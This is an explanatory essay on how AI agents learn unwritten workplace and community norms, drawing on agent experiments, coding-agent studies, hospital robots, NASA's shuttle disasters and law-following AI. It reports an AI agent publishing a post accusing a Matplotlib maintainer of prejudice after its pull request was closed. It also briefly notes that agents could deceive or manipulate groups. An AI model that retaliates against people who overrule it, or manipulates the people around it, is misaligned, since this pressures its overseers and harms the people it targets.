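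In the training exercises, the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 84%. But when it then played as a newcomer, it still hardly revised its guesses after watching others. It had learned to judge a move when asked, but it did not use this skill to work out the norm for itself. A larger model might respond better to the same training, but nobody has tested this.

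### A debate with an unwritten entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested norm learning through conversation. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, discusses 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with two established agents that know a hidden norm about how to write messages. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the established agents share their reasoning, which makes the newcomer more likely to answer correctly. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly observes in the early discussions and takes part more often in later ones.

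Of the 48 norms, 38 come from ordinary writing instructions, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words or opening with "Great question!" The other ten use invented words. One requires an agent to write "drendal" instead of "and".

A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates almost never learned the norm, and this was still true when Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, took its place. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to rewrite the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

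- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the way the established agents communicate in past transcripts.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the draft to fit that description.
- The contrastive module looks for differences between the established agents' messages and the newcomer's rejected ones.
- The theory-of-mind module keeps notes on its own guess and on what each established agent seems to believe, and revises the guess after every debate.

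All four helped, but the results were erratic. Direct Edit did best, producing messages that followed the norm about 61% of the time. The model running the module also made a large difference. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano managed about 35%. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm of starting messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same kind of norm for "zorbax" under 2% of the time. The two norms are equally simple, so difficulty cannot explain the gap.

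Norms that required one small insertion were the easiest, at 61%, while norms that required using a word an exact number of times were among the hardest, at 17%. Some of the failures on these exact-count norms were probably counting errors. The experiment separates learning a norm from carrying it out less clearly than NormGym, which includes a test of a model that already knows the norm.

### Copying habits along with the norm

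In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave the established agents personal habits unrelated to the norm. If the norm is to include a smiley face, for instance, one agent might also write everything in lower case, and nobody minds if the others don't. A good newcomer would adopt the smiley face and ignore the lower case. Wynn and colleagues call copying such habits over-imitation, a term psychologists use for copying actions that serve no purpose in a task.

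Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits involved a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module identified the lightning bolt but inferred that every message had to include all four. It also assigned each a made-up purpose, such as using the star to mark secondary points in lists.

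Copying everything is a reasonable precaution, because an extra star does no harm, while leaving out the one required symbol shuts the newcomer out of the conversation. But the newcomer never discovers which symbol is required, because it never sends a message without the others.

Wynn and colleagues told Direct Edit to make the draft consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, so it was following instructions when it copied a habit. The other modules are better evidence of a real weakness. The prompt for the contrastive module defined a norm as something that leads to exclusion if an agent doesn't follow it, and the theory-of-mind prompt asked for features present in every established agent's message. These instructions should have ruled out the habits, which belonged to individual agents. The two modules copied somewhat less than Infer + Edit, but they still copied a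 lot.

Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet and setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these habits would run out of words for the answer or the norm.

Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following norms, lost more than half its performance on both measures. The drop was largest for the combinations that had copied most before, and Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that these combinations kept copying even though it hurt their performance. That is probably right, but the new habits could also have made the norm harder to learn, since a single emoji is harder to spot beside a sonnet.

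Young children over-imitate too, and psychologists think they often do it because they take an adult's odd action to be a norm. But Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschool children copied unnecessary actions selectively, taking material costs into account, a result that Wynn and colleagues contrast with their own. The children arguably had an easier problem, because in a physical task a child can often see which actions are needed. A newcomer in the debate could not see why one symbol opened the conversation and another didn't, and had to infer this from who received an answer. Even so, the children copied less when copying had material costs, which the models apparently failed to do.

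### Do models merely imitate?

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate without working out which behaviours a community enforces. Li and colleagues report more favourable results in NormGym. They took eight norms on which Sol had passed every test and gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that nobody enforced, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. Sol still passed every test on six of the norms and never mistook the extra behaviour for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each banned a door. In one of these, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way to each other.

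An obvious reason for the difference is that Sol is far more capable than the models that ran the modules in the debate. Small open models also failed almost completely in NormGym. In addition, Li and colleagues chose norms that Sol had already mastered, so they were testing whether a distraction would worsen its good performance. Sol might have been easier to mislead on harder norms.

The sanctions also differed in how much information they carried. A red cross marks a single move as soon as an agent makes it, whereas "No response." rejects a whole message and leaves the newcomer to work out what was wrong or missing. An agent that receives such vague feedback has more reason to copy everything.

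Finally, the two experiments define failure differently. Wynn and colleagues measured how often newcomers copied habits, whereas a newcomer in NormGym could keep any number of pointless habits and still pass. Opus 5's invented requirements suggest that the strongest models also struggle to separate norms from other regularities, even when they pass. The experiments' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. A strong model with clear feedback can often find the norm, but it tends to add things that aren't part of it.

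### What the experiments leave out

Both experiments made sanctions unusually easy to learn from, because the offender received one immediately after every violation. Human sanctions are often slow, private or inconsistent, like the lost orders of Macaulay's manufacturers. In NormGym, a complaint that arrived eleven steps late would usually concern a move that had dropped out of the model's record. If other agents complained only to each other, the newcomer would lose its best source of information, since the models learned most from sanctions they received themselves. If agents ignored most violations, 173 moves without a red cross would be weaker evidence against a guess.

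In both experiments, the norms stayed fixed and the established agents all enforced the same one. Neither included a dispute like the one in East Pokot, where two groups sincerely disagreed about which norm applied. The established agents were also programs or language models, which did not have bad moods, make exceptions for friends or object to the newcomer simply because it was a machine.

Using arbitrary norms ensures that a model which follows a norm has learned it, but it also makes the tests less like real life, where many norms have a purpose that a model could guess. A norm against blocking a wheelchair ramp should be easier to learn than one about which way a queue bends. A local norm that contradicts what is usual elsewhere might be harder. Both experiments avoided this problem by choosing norms that models were unlikely to have encountered.

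These results may soon be out of date. *Reading the Room* appeared in October 2026 and NormGym a month later, and as of early December there seem to be no published results on either test for newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the small open models, which suggests that more capable models learn norms better. But Opus 5's low score on allocation norms suggests that improvement may be uneven, and neither experiment shows how much of the improvement would remain if sanctions were slower or more private.

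Both newcomers were also unable to ask anyone for help, something most human newcomers do within the first hour. A new care worker who couldn't work out the snack queue would ask a colleague.

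## Asking people and writing norms down

Human newcomers ask colleagues mostly about how to do the work. *Newcomer Information-Seeking* (Morrison, 1993) surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. The accountants got technical information mainly by asking other people, but learned other things, including the demands of their role, mainly by watching.

One likely reason is that some questions are easier to ask than others. People expect a beginner to ask how the audit software works, but a new accountant who asks whether people really stay until seven may look lazy. Asking and watching both seem worth the effort. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007) pooled 70 samples of newcomers, and its results generally supported a model in which seeking information gives people a clearer idea of their role, more confidence and more acceptance from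 colleagues. These then affect how well they perform and whether they stay in the job. The model treats information seeking as a single factor, so the study doesn't show that asking works better than watching.

An AI agent has less reason than a person to worry about looking lazy, so it could ask about norms more freely. But each question takes somebody's time, and the answer may not be worth it.

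### Why answers can mislead

A colleague's honest answer can still mislead. If the care robot asks a nurse when residents have breakfast, she will probably say seven o'clock, the time given in the handbook. She may assume the robot wants the official rule, or she may be reluctant to tell her employer's machine that the staff ignore it. The robot would then wake everyone at seven and get the same rebuke as if it had never asked.

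Even people who want to help find some norms hard to explain, such as how close to stand to someone. They may say "use your common sense", which is reasonable advice for a human colleague but nearly useless to a robot that learned its common sense elsewhere. The robot would learn more by asking about a particular case, such as whether it is in anyone's way right now.

People may also describe themselves as better behaved than they are, as Ellickson suspected a few landowners in Shasta County did. The answer can depend on whom the newcomer asks, as it did in the companies Macaulay studied.

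Asking can still reveal things that watching can't. Larry Brennan's explanation was the only evidence that he minded losing his hay. The robot could get better answers by asking about events, with questions like "What happened the last time someone woke a resident at seven?", which are harder to answer from the handbook. It should also ask separately what colleagues do and what they think others should do, since Bicchieri's work shows these can differ.

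### A delivery robot on two wards

For *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) did ethnographic fieldwork at a hospital that used a delivery robot called TUG. It carried drugs between wards, found its own way through corridors and lifts, and announced when it had arrived. According to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, staff on the post-natal ward loved the robot, and one called it "my buddy", but staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying. Part of the trouble was that the robot could neither tell nor ask whether it had come at a good time.

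In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot explains why staff on the post-natal ward found the robot easier to accept. Emergencies were rarer there, staff had fewer things to do at once, and someone was always available to load the linen. Boinot concludes that designers should fit a robot to the working culture of the unit it will join rather than the hospital as a whole.

Workload probably explains at least as much of the difference as norms do. If the robot had been able to predict when oncology nurses would tolerate an interruption, it could have waited in the corridor until then, but it would still have needed someone to unload it. Asking a busy nurse whether this was a good moment would have been another interruption, so someone would have had to ask the ward's staff in advance and give the robot the answer.

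### Code that works but that maintainers reject

People write down much more in software projects than in hospital wards, and AI agents already work on software projects every day. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it. Automated tests can check that the change works, but maintainers also expect it to suit the project.

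*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared these two standards on 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, while the original tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. These are rough estimates from a few cases, and METR's reviewers did not maintain either project.

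METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study that used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written using five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68%. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a full score. Even so, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed.

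Unwritten norms account for only part of this gap. Some of the rejected code did not fix the problem or broke something else, which would be a fault in any project. Other code was too long or ignored the project's standards, but METR did not record which of those standards were written down. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* also notes that people wrote these tasks for one another, often during long discussions, so the description of a problem does not always match the code that maintainers eventually merged.

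The 68% figure also means that the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. The lack of their usual automated checks may explain some of these rejections, but standards had probably also changed over time or differed between maintainers. An agent that asked one maintainer what the project expects might therefore get an answer that another would dispute.

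The agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents probably do better.

### An agent and a beginner's task

Maintainers can also object to who did the work. On 10 February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, proposing to replace one function with a faster equivalent. According to its own account, *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, which made the automated checks fail because the two functions treat some data differently. It then limited the change to cases where the replacement was safe. The request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's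 *PR #31132*, cited speed gains of 24% and 36%.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The task was a "good first issue", an easy job that the project reserves for new human contributors so they can learn how to work with the project. If an agent does the job, no new contributor learns from it. Fuqua, in *agentic smack down*, compares an agent doing such a job to a robot that turns up at a volunteer orientation and eats all the sandwiches.

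The agent responded by publishing a post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh told it that a contributor who disagrees with a decision should first ask for an explanation, and that it could have learned why the project would not accept its work by reading the comments on the issue beforehand. The agent apologised on 11 February. In the apology, which survives as Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, it agreed that it should have asked for clarification and promised to read projects' policies first.

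The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and published its instructions, which included not standing down when it was right and asking for help only after trying to work things out for itself. When it reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The case is therefore uncertain evidence of what agents do when left alone, but better evidence of how easily an agent can miss a norm that the regular contributors take for granted.

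The agent might not have learned from the project's main document that good first issues were meant for people. In late 2025, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* described these issues as particularly suited to new contributors, but did not reserve them for humans. It allowed people to use AI on code as long as they fully understood the result. By 23 February 2026, the policy also banned bots and agents from posting AI-generated content, though it is unclear whether that ban was in force when the agent made its request. Matplotlib now says it will close AI-generated pull requests for good first issues, because these issues are meant to bring in people who may stay with the project.

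### Instruction files

Many projects now keep a file of instructions for AI agents alongside their code, often named AGENTS.md. Coding agents read it before they start work, and it typically contains the commands for building and testing the software and the conventions that new code should follow. A file like this can also cover conduct. In *AI PR policy*, McGugan proposes a separate file, AI_POLICY.md, which would set out the conditions on which a project accepts AI-generated pull requests. McGugan hopes that agents will learn to look for this file, and until then plans to link to it when closing bad pull requests.

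GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in NormGym when it was told the norm, which suggests that such files could help a great deal. But NormGym gave the model one complete and correct norm. A real project has many norms, and its files may leave some out or be out of date.

Good documentation does not guarantee that an agent will act on it. METR described the two projects in its 2025 study as highly structured and well documented, yet the agent's code fell short on documentation and tests. METR suggested that the agent might have done better with instructions written for the project and good examples of finished work, but did not try either.

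Maintainers also can't write down a norm until they notice that newcomers need it, and they often notice only when someone breaks it. A contributor in the forum discussion *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era* describes a pull request that maintainers rejected because of constraints that weren't obvious beforehand. The contributor suggests having an AI tool search a project's past discussions before anyone writes code. An agent could then learn some of what it would learn by asking, without taking up a maintainer's time. The search would also find objections nobody had thought to turn into a rule.

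### Institutions that answer agents' questions

A file in one project cannot help an agent that deals with hundreds of suppliers or customers. The essay that defined normative competence and normative compliance also proposes Model Specification Institutions, which would answer agents' questions about a community's standards while the agents work.

Such an institution might be a citizens' assembly, an expert panel, an online jury or an oversight board. The community would select its members by democratic procedures, much as courts choose juries by procedures set in law. By contrast, when AI developers collect public opinions for training their models, they select the participants themselves.

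Each institution would publish a document setting out the community's standards, with examples of behaviour that meets them. It would also publish a reward model, a program that scores behaviour, which developers could use in training. An agent could consult the document when deciding what to do. If the document did not settle the matter, the agent could ask an online service whether the action is acceptable. The service could refer the question to a human jury or predict what a jury would decide, and the institution would keep the predictions accurate by regularly putting real cases to a jury.

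Suppose a local politician urges a retailer's purchasing agent to drop a supplier. A retailers' trade association could run an institution with a written commitment that members' agents will resist political pressure. If the supplier had only opposed the politician's re-election, that general commitment might be enough. If the politician alleges unfair labour practices, the agent may have to ask the institution, because the answer could depend on whether a court has ruled on them. Retailers would be free not to join. Where a community does not want to leave a matter to individual choice, a government could run a similar service, for example to confirm that a court order is valid.

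The essay presents this as a research agenda, not a working system. The approach suits questions that thousands of agents will face better than questions about a single workplace. For a question about the snack queue in a care home, a robot would do better with one named member of staff to ask than with a jury.

A jury's answer may also differ from what an agent would learn by watching, because jurors decide what people should accept, while suppliers may go on punishing behaviour that the jurors would accept. In a land dispute like the one in East Pokot, whoever chose the jurors would have done much to decide the case.

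### Whether writing a norm down changes it

A common objection to all these schemes is that writing a norm down changes it. Practice may change while the document stays the same, which is presumably how the care home ended up with a breakfast time that nobody keeps. Writing also forces people to be precise about limits they had left vague. Two weeks after the Matplotlib dispute, a member of another open-source project, NuttX, proposed adopting Matplotlib's AI policy almost word for word. Jehudi (2026) objected that the ban on agents was too strict, because a person might write the code and use AI only to explain it to reviewers, which could especially help someone whose first language is not English.

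The NuttX proposal shows that documents can also misrepresent a community when a project borrows its policy, because the text may record what a different project's members wanted. *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy* gives understandable reasons for borrowing: AI-generated requests were increasing, maintainers needed something to point to, and a long argument over wording would waste time. But that argument might also have revealed where SciPy's own members disagreed. An agent that read the adopted policy could not tell which parts they cared about.

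Supporters of written norms can reply that unwritten ones change too, and that a recognised institution makes the change easier to follow. When a legislature requires seat belts, people know what the new rule is and when it starts. Unwritten norms change without a set date, so newcomers may keep following one that everyone else has dropped. Documents can also be updated, as when Matplotlib revised its guide within months. And an institution that judges individual cases does not have to define every boundary in advance.

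This is a good reply where a community wants everyone to follow the same norm and can keep the text up to date. It works less well for favours, such as the leniency between grain merchants, which Bernstein thought courts would discourage by enforcing it. Similarly, care home staff can quietly let a tired resident sleep through breakfast, but once the manager writes this into the handbook, an inspector may ask who authorised it and relatives may ask why it didn't happen on Tuesday. The robot could instead keep a dated note that staff usually let tired residents sleep, and ask the nurse on duty if it is unsure about a particular morning.

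## When a local practice deserves to be followed

A robot with that note knows what the staff do about breakfast, but it still has to decide whether to do the same. The staff might also sign for safety checks they never made, and the robot could learn that practice just as easily. Normative competence and sanction regret would not distinguish between the two practices, because both measures take a community's classification as given. An agent could therefore score perfectly on both while helping a group do something terrible.

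### Knowledge that the rules leave out

The best argument for giving weight to local practice is that people who do a job often know things that the rule-maker didn't. Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, calls this practical knowledge mētis, a Greek word usually translated as "cunning". One of his examples is the harbour pilot, who takes over from an experienced ocean captain near a major port because the pilot knows its currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of that knowledge would be useless in another port.

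Trade unions have long used work-to-rule strikes, in which employees follow every written rule, do only what their job descriptions require, and bring the work almost to a halt. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, the heavy equipment maker, workers went back to the engineers' official procedures and dropped the faster methods they had devised themselves, knowing this would slow the work and lower its quality. Scott concludes that formal rules always depend on informal practices that the rules do not recognise and cannot create. An AI agent that did only what its written instructions required would unintentionally be working to rule all the time.

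These strikes are good evidence that written rules are not enough to run a factory, but weaker evidence for any particular shortcut, since strikers want the rules to look bad.

Scott does not oppose formal rules as such, and one of his examples shows why. Long before vaccination, people in India, China, the Middle East and Europe protected themselves from smallpox by scratching material from mild cases into the skin. Between 1% and 3% died of the treatment, whereas an epidemic killed one or two in six. Edward Jenner's vaccine, which drew on similar local knowledge about cowpox, killed only about one in a thousand. The older practice was worth following, but only until the vaccine was available.

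People also rely on a practice, whether or not it contains special knowledge. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, stable classifications let people predict what others will punish and plan accordingly. Alanya's fishers could just as well have moved west first and east later, but a fisher who reversed the order alone would take someone else's spot. Reliance is a reason not to depart from a practice without warning, but it isn't evidence that the practice is good, since people can also come to rely on bribes.

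### Risks that become routine

Scott judges practical knowledge by whether it works, for example whether a ship arrives safely. This is a good test when mistakes are frequent and obvious, but a poor one when failure is rare and catastrophic.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 because seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket joint. All seven people aboard died. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, a second seal had held each time, and NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

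The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. In *System Effects*, she explains why each decision seemed reasonable to the people making it. Every mission had some anomalies. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Eventually the damage became so common that they took it as a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

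Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. This was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Even if one launch in 25 failed on average, there would be a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row.

Vaughan found that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion. The agency had a four-level review, open to all, in which engineers were supposed to challenge each other's assessments. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, and the internal safety office got its money from the organisation it was checking. Staff were convinced that they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. An agent that checked only whether each launch had official approval would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would have had to compare the damage with the original requirement rather than with what NASA had accepted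 last time.

The shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it, and foam had been coming off for years. The board that investigated found strong parallels with Vaughan's account of Challenger, but she worked for the board, so she is not an independent source on the resemblance. However, the long record of damage before each accident doesn't depend on her interpretation.

### Norms that most members privately reject

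NASA's engineers believed in what they were doing, but pluralistic ignorance can sustain a practice that most people privately oppose. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied a case among young married men in Saudi Arabia, where few wives worked outside the home and husbands usually made the final decision about it. Until 2011 the law required a woman to have a male guardian's permission to take a job, and many firms kept asking for it afterwards.

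The researchers recruited 500 men in Riyadh and put them in groups of 30 from the same area, so that the average man knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many in their group had agreed, even though they had an incentive to guess correctly.

The researchers then told half of the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their group. Each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the men who had heard the figure chose the app, compared with 23% of those who had not. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The study was too small to detect whether more wives were employed.

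The men might have given the answer they thought researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey in which half of the men answered in a way that concealed their individual opinions. Support among them was 80%, close to the 82% among men asked directly. Answers to a narrow question can still hide disagreement. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family.

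An agent that watched these households, or asked men what their neighbours thought, would have badly misjudged what most men wanted. It would have needed to ask many men privately for their own opinions, and to ask the women too. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' opinions only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them by a lot. If nobody talks about a practice, an agent should be slower to assume that people agree with it.

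### Norms that make outsiders pay

Members may also sincerely support a norm because the harm falls on other people. Maine's lobster fishers divide coastal waters into territories, each belonging to the boats of one harbour. National Fisherman's *Lobstermen's rules* explains that nobody prints the boundaries. A fisher who sets traps across a boundary may find the traps open and the lobsters gone. In the worst cases, people have sunk boats, burned docks and shot lobstermen. The state did not recognise the territories, and *Capturing the Commons* describes fishers defending them by secretly and illegally destroying gear.

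A harbour's members get the nearby lobsters to themselves. They may also protect the stock by keeping boats out, which would benefit more people. But outsiders lose gear and income, and they have little say in where the boundary runs except by force of numbers. Cardoso (2020) describes how Bar Harbor's fishers lost much of their territory in Frenchman Bay to other harbours as the number of licence holders rose.

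The norm can hurt members too. A lifelong resident of the island of Matinicus who was recovering from heart surgery hired a man from the mainland to tend 400 of his traps. Soundings' *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict* reports the islander's later lawsuit, which alleged that several boats surrounded the hired man and threatened to destroy his gear. The suit also alleged that 380 of the islander's traps were cut, destroyed or taken the following month.

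An agent that planned trips for a lobster boat would need to know the boundaries between harbours' waters, if only to keep the crew safe. It could stay out of another harbour's water without helping to cut a stranger's traps, just as an agent in Shasta County could tolerate its neighbours' norms without helping anyone shoot cattle. This distinction between following a norm and enforcing it matters because the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that AI agents should do both, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law.

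### Staged behaviour and sanctions

The practices in these cases were at least real, but someone who would gain from a false norm could act it out in front of an agent. For example, a resident who wanted the front lift to himself might scold the delivery robot whenever it got in. A group of suppliers could all pretend to be offended by a contract term they merely disliked.

Li and colleagues did not test for this, because every sanction in NormGym marked a real violation. But their models learned most from sanctions on themselves, so a few false rebukes aimed at an agent might mislead it. Staged behaviour might mislead it even without rebukes, since the newcomers Wynn and colleagues tested copied habits that nobody enforced. Wynn and colleagues also warn of the reverse danger, that agents good at fitting in could deceive or manipulate the groups they join.

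Considering this possibility greatly changes the result of the earlier lift calculation, in which one rebuke raised the robot's belief in the norm from 20% to 88%. Suppose the robot now allows a 10% chance that, if there is no norm, someone is staging one and will scold it on every ride. The first rebuke then raises its belief only to 41%. A second rebuke on the next ride lowers it to 18%, because residents enforcing a real norm would object to only three rides in ten. After the same two rebukes, a robot that never considered staging would be more than 99% sure of the norm. A resident staging a norm could be harder to detect if they scolded the robot only some of the time.

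The robot is better protected if it looks for evidence that would be hard to stage. It can check whether residents also scold each other for the same thing, and whether people with no connection to the first complainant object too. Messages or notices from before anyone knew a robot was coming are particularly useful, although someone could forge those as well.

Sincere people can create much the same problem. The Shasta cattlemen who rebuked a man for paying trespass damages were protecting their own interests. An agent that treated their rebuke as the opinion of the whole county would have learned the wrong norm.

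### Five questions about a practice

An agent or its designer could use these cases to draw up questions to ask before adopting a practice:

1. Who bears the cost? A practice needs closer scrutiny if its followers get the benefits and others pay, as in Maine.
2. Would the people affected endorse it if someone asked them? The Saudi study is a reason to ask privately, and to ask people what they think themselves.
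3. Would it survive being made public? A practice that works only because someone doesn't know about it is probably taking advantage of them. Openness is not enough, though, since the whole of NASA knew about the O-rings.
4. How severe would the harm be if the written rule was right? If the answer is a death, a few years without an accident should count for little.
5. Does the evidence come from people with an interest in the answer? If it does, the agent should look for someone who gains nothing either way.

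These questions have something in common with Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined judge who is fair-minded and well informed. But Smith's spectator judges by the community's standards, while answering the first two questions also requires taking people outside it into account.

Staff at the care home let late sleepers miss the seven o'clock breakfast, which is a benign practice. For a harmful one, suppose the handbook tells staff to look in on every resident every two hours at night. Staff have stopped these checks because opening the doors wakes people, but they still sign the sheet for them.

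| Question | Letting late sleepers lie | Signing for checks nobody made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears the cost? | Mainly the kitchen, which serves some meals late | Residents, who could lie injured for hours |
| Would those affected endorse it? | Most residents probably would | They might like the quiet, but not the false record |
| Would it survive being made public? | Yes, perhaps after some awkward questions | No, because relatives and inspectors trust the sheet |
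| How severe is the harm if the rule was right? | Usually a late meal | Possibly a death |
| Is the evidence from interested people? | Partly, but residents can confirm it | Yes, from the staff whose work it saves |

The robot should let residents sleep unless their medication requires them to eat at a set time. It should not sign for checks that nobody made. The staff may be right that the checks harm residents by waking them, and the rule-maker may not have known this. That is a good reason to ask the manager for a quieter way of checking, but it does not justify a false record. If the staff reply that nobody has come to harm so far, they are reasoning much as NASA did before its shuttle disasters.

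### Where the questions give no clear answer

The first two questions depend on who counts as affected. If only a harbour's own fishers count, almost any exclusion passes. If everyone who might like to fish there counts, hardly any community could keep a shared resource to itself, and Alanya's rota might fail too, because it also lists who is eligible. Some affected people cannot answer. A resident with severe dementia may be unable to say whether she minds the night checks, and the relatives who speak for her may have their own interests.

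A practice can be harmless even if it would not survive becoming public. Grain merchants who quietly accept late loads might stop if everyone heard about it, because other buyers would expect the same favour. A more useful test is whether the secrecy deceives someone who is relying on the truth, as the night-check sheet does and the merchants' leniency does not.

Judging severity requires knowing what the rule is for, and a handbook often gives no reasons. The robot might treat the seven o'clock breakfast as only a convenience for the kitchen when the manager chose that time to fit the medication round.

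An agent also can't simply ignore people who stand to gain from a practice, because they often know the most about it. Scott notes that craftsmen, guilds and men in general have often kept practical knowledge to themselves because they benefit from the monopoly. Harbour pilots earn their living from ships that need a pilot, but they still know where the sandbars are. The agent should check what such people say against results where possible, though results are least informative about the rare disasters that matter most.

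The law of the wider society settles some extreme cases. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that American religious groups may shun members who dress immodestly, but they may not physically abuse children. In less extreme cases, two careful people could answer all five questions honestly and still disagree about whether to follow a practice.

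## Who decides when a rule and a practice conflict

When two careful people disagree about a practice, they can let another person or institution decide. An AI agent needs to know whom to defer to. Suppose a clothes shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days, but staff routinely accept returns up to a week late, and the owner has never mentioned this to them. An AI agent now handles the shop's refund requests, and a customer asks for a refund on an unworn shirt on day 34. The agent could defer to the law, the staff and customers, or the owner.

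### Putting the law first

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law. They expect agents to become as good as human experts at anything people do with a computer, which would include committing crimes. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order. They also want the law to impose duties on agents directly. Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this their central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, because the agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

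The argument is most persuasive for governments. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them any government power. An official who wants to break the law usually needs the help of many employees, some of whom may refuse. Agents that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle.

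An agent that obeyed every law would often act absurdly. A few American states still have laws against adultery that prosecutors almost never use, and such an agent might refuse to book a hotel room there for a married man and his girlfriend. O'Keefe and his co-authors avoid this by asking agents to follow a defined set of laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law, that can exclude trivial and obsolete ones. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which laws to include. The set would presumably include a law against shooting a neighbour's cattle, even though many people in Shasta County condoned the shooting.

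The legal scholar John Nay makes a different case for law in *Law Informs Code* (2022), treating it more as information about what a society values than as a threat. Legislators and judges turn vague public values into directions that a machine can read, and they have long had to deal with the fact that nobody can foresee every case. They often use broad standards, such as "reasonable care", and courts work out how these apply in each new situation. On this view, even an obsolete law gives an agent some information, but a law that no court has applied for a century is weak evidence of what people want now.

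The law is a better guide to local values in some places than in others. Where officials openly take bribes, the law against bribery is a better guide than behaviour to what many people think is right. But in Shasta County's open range, the law on stray cattle would mislead an agent.

Neither argument settles whether the shop should give the refund. In many places, the law doesn't require a shop to take back an undamaged shirt because the customer changed her mind, or prevent the shop from being more generous than its own policy. Most workplace conflicts between rules and practices are similar, since the rule is usually in a handbook rather than in law. A law-following agent would check that both options were legal and then need some other way to choose.

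### Letting the community decide

Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors would have the agent look to whatever classifies actions as acceptable or unacceptable in the community it has joined. That may be common opinion, but it may also be a court, so this position does not reject law.

This makes obsolete laws easier to handle. Nobody needs to list them, because a law that nobody enforces or expects others to follow has already dropped out of the community's classification. The care home's ban on phones would drop out too. Unfortunately, so would the two-hourly night checks if staff had all stopped making them. The law-first position does better on the night checks, as long as they are legally required and whoever wrote the agent's list included them.

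The agent also has to decide which community's norms to follow. The shop's staff may think it mean to turn away a regular customer for being four days late. The owner may think the staff are giving away her money. Customers who keep to the deadline might side with either. A retailers' association could settle the matter for its members through the kind of institution that Hadfield and her co-authors propose. Until one does, an agent that learned only from the staff would treat the staff's view as everyone's.

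### Instructions from the principal, limits from the developer

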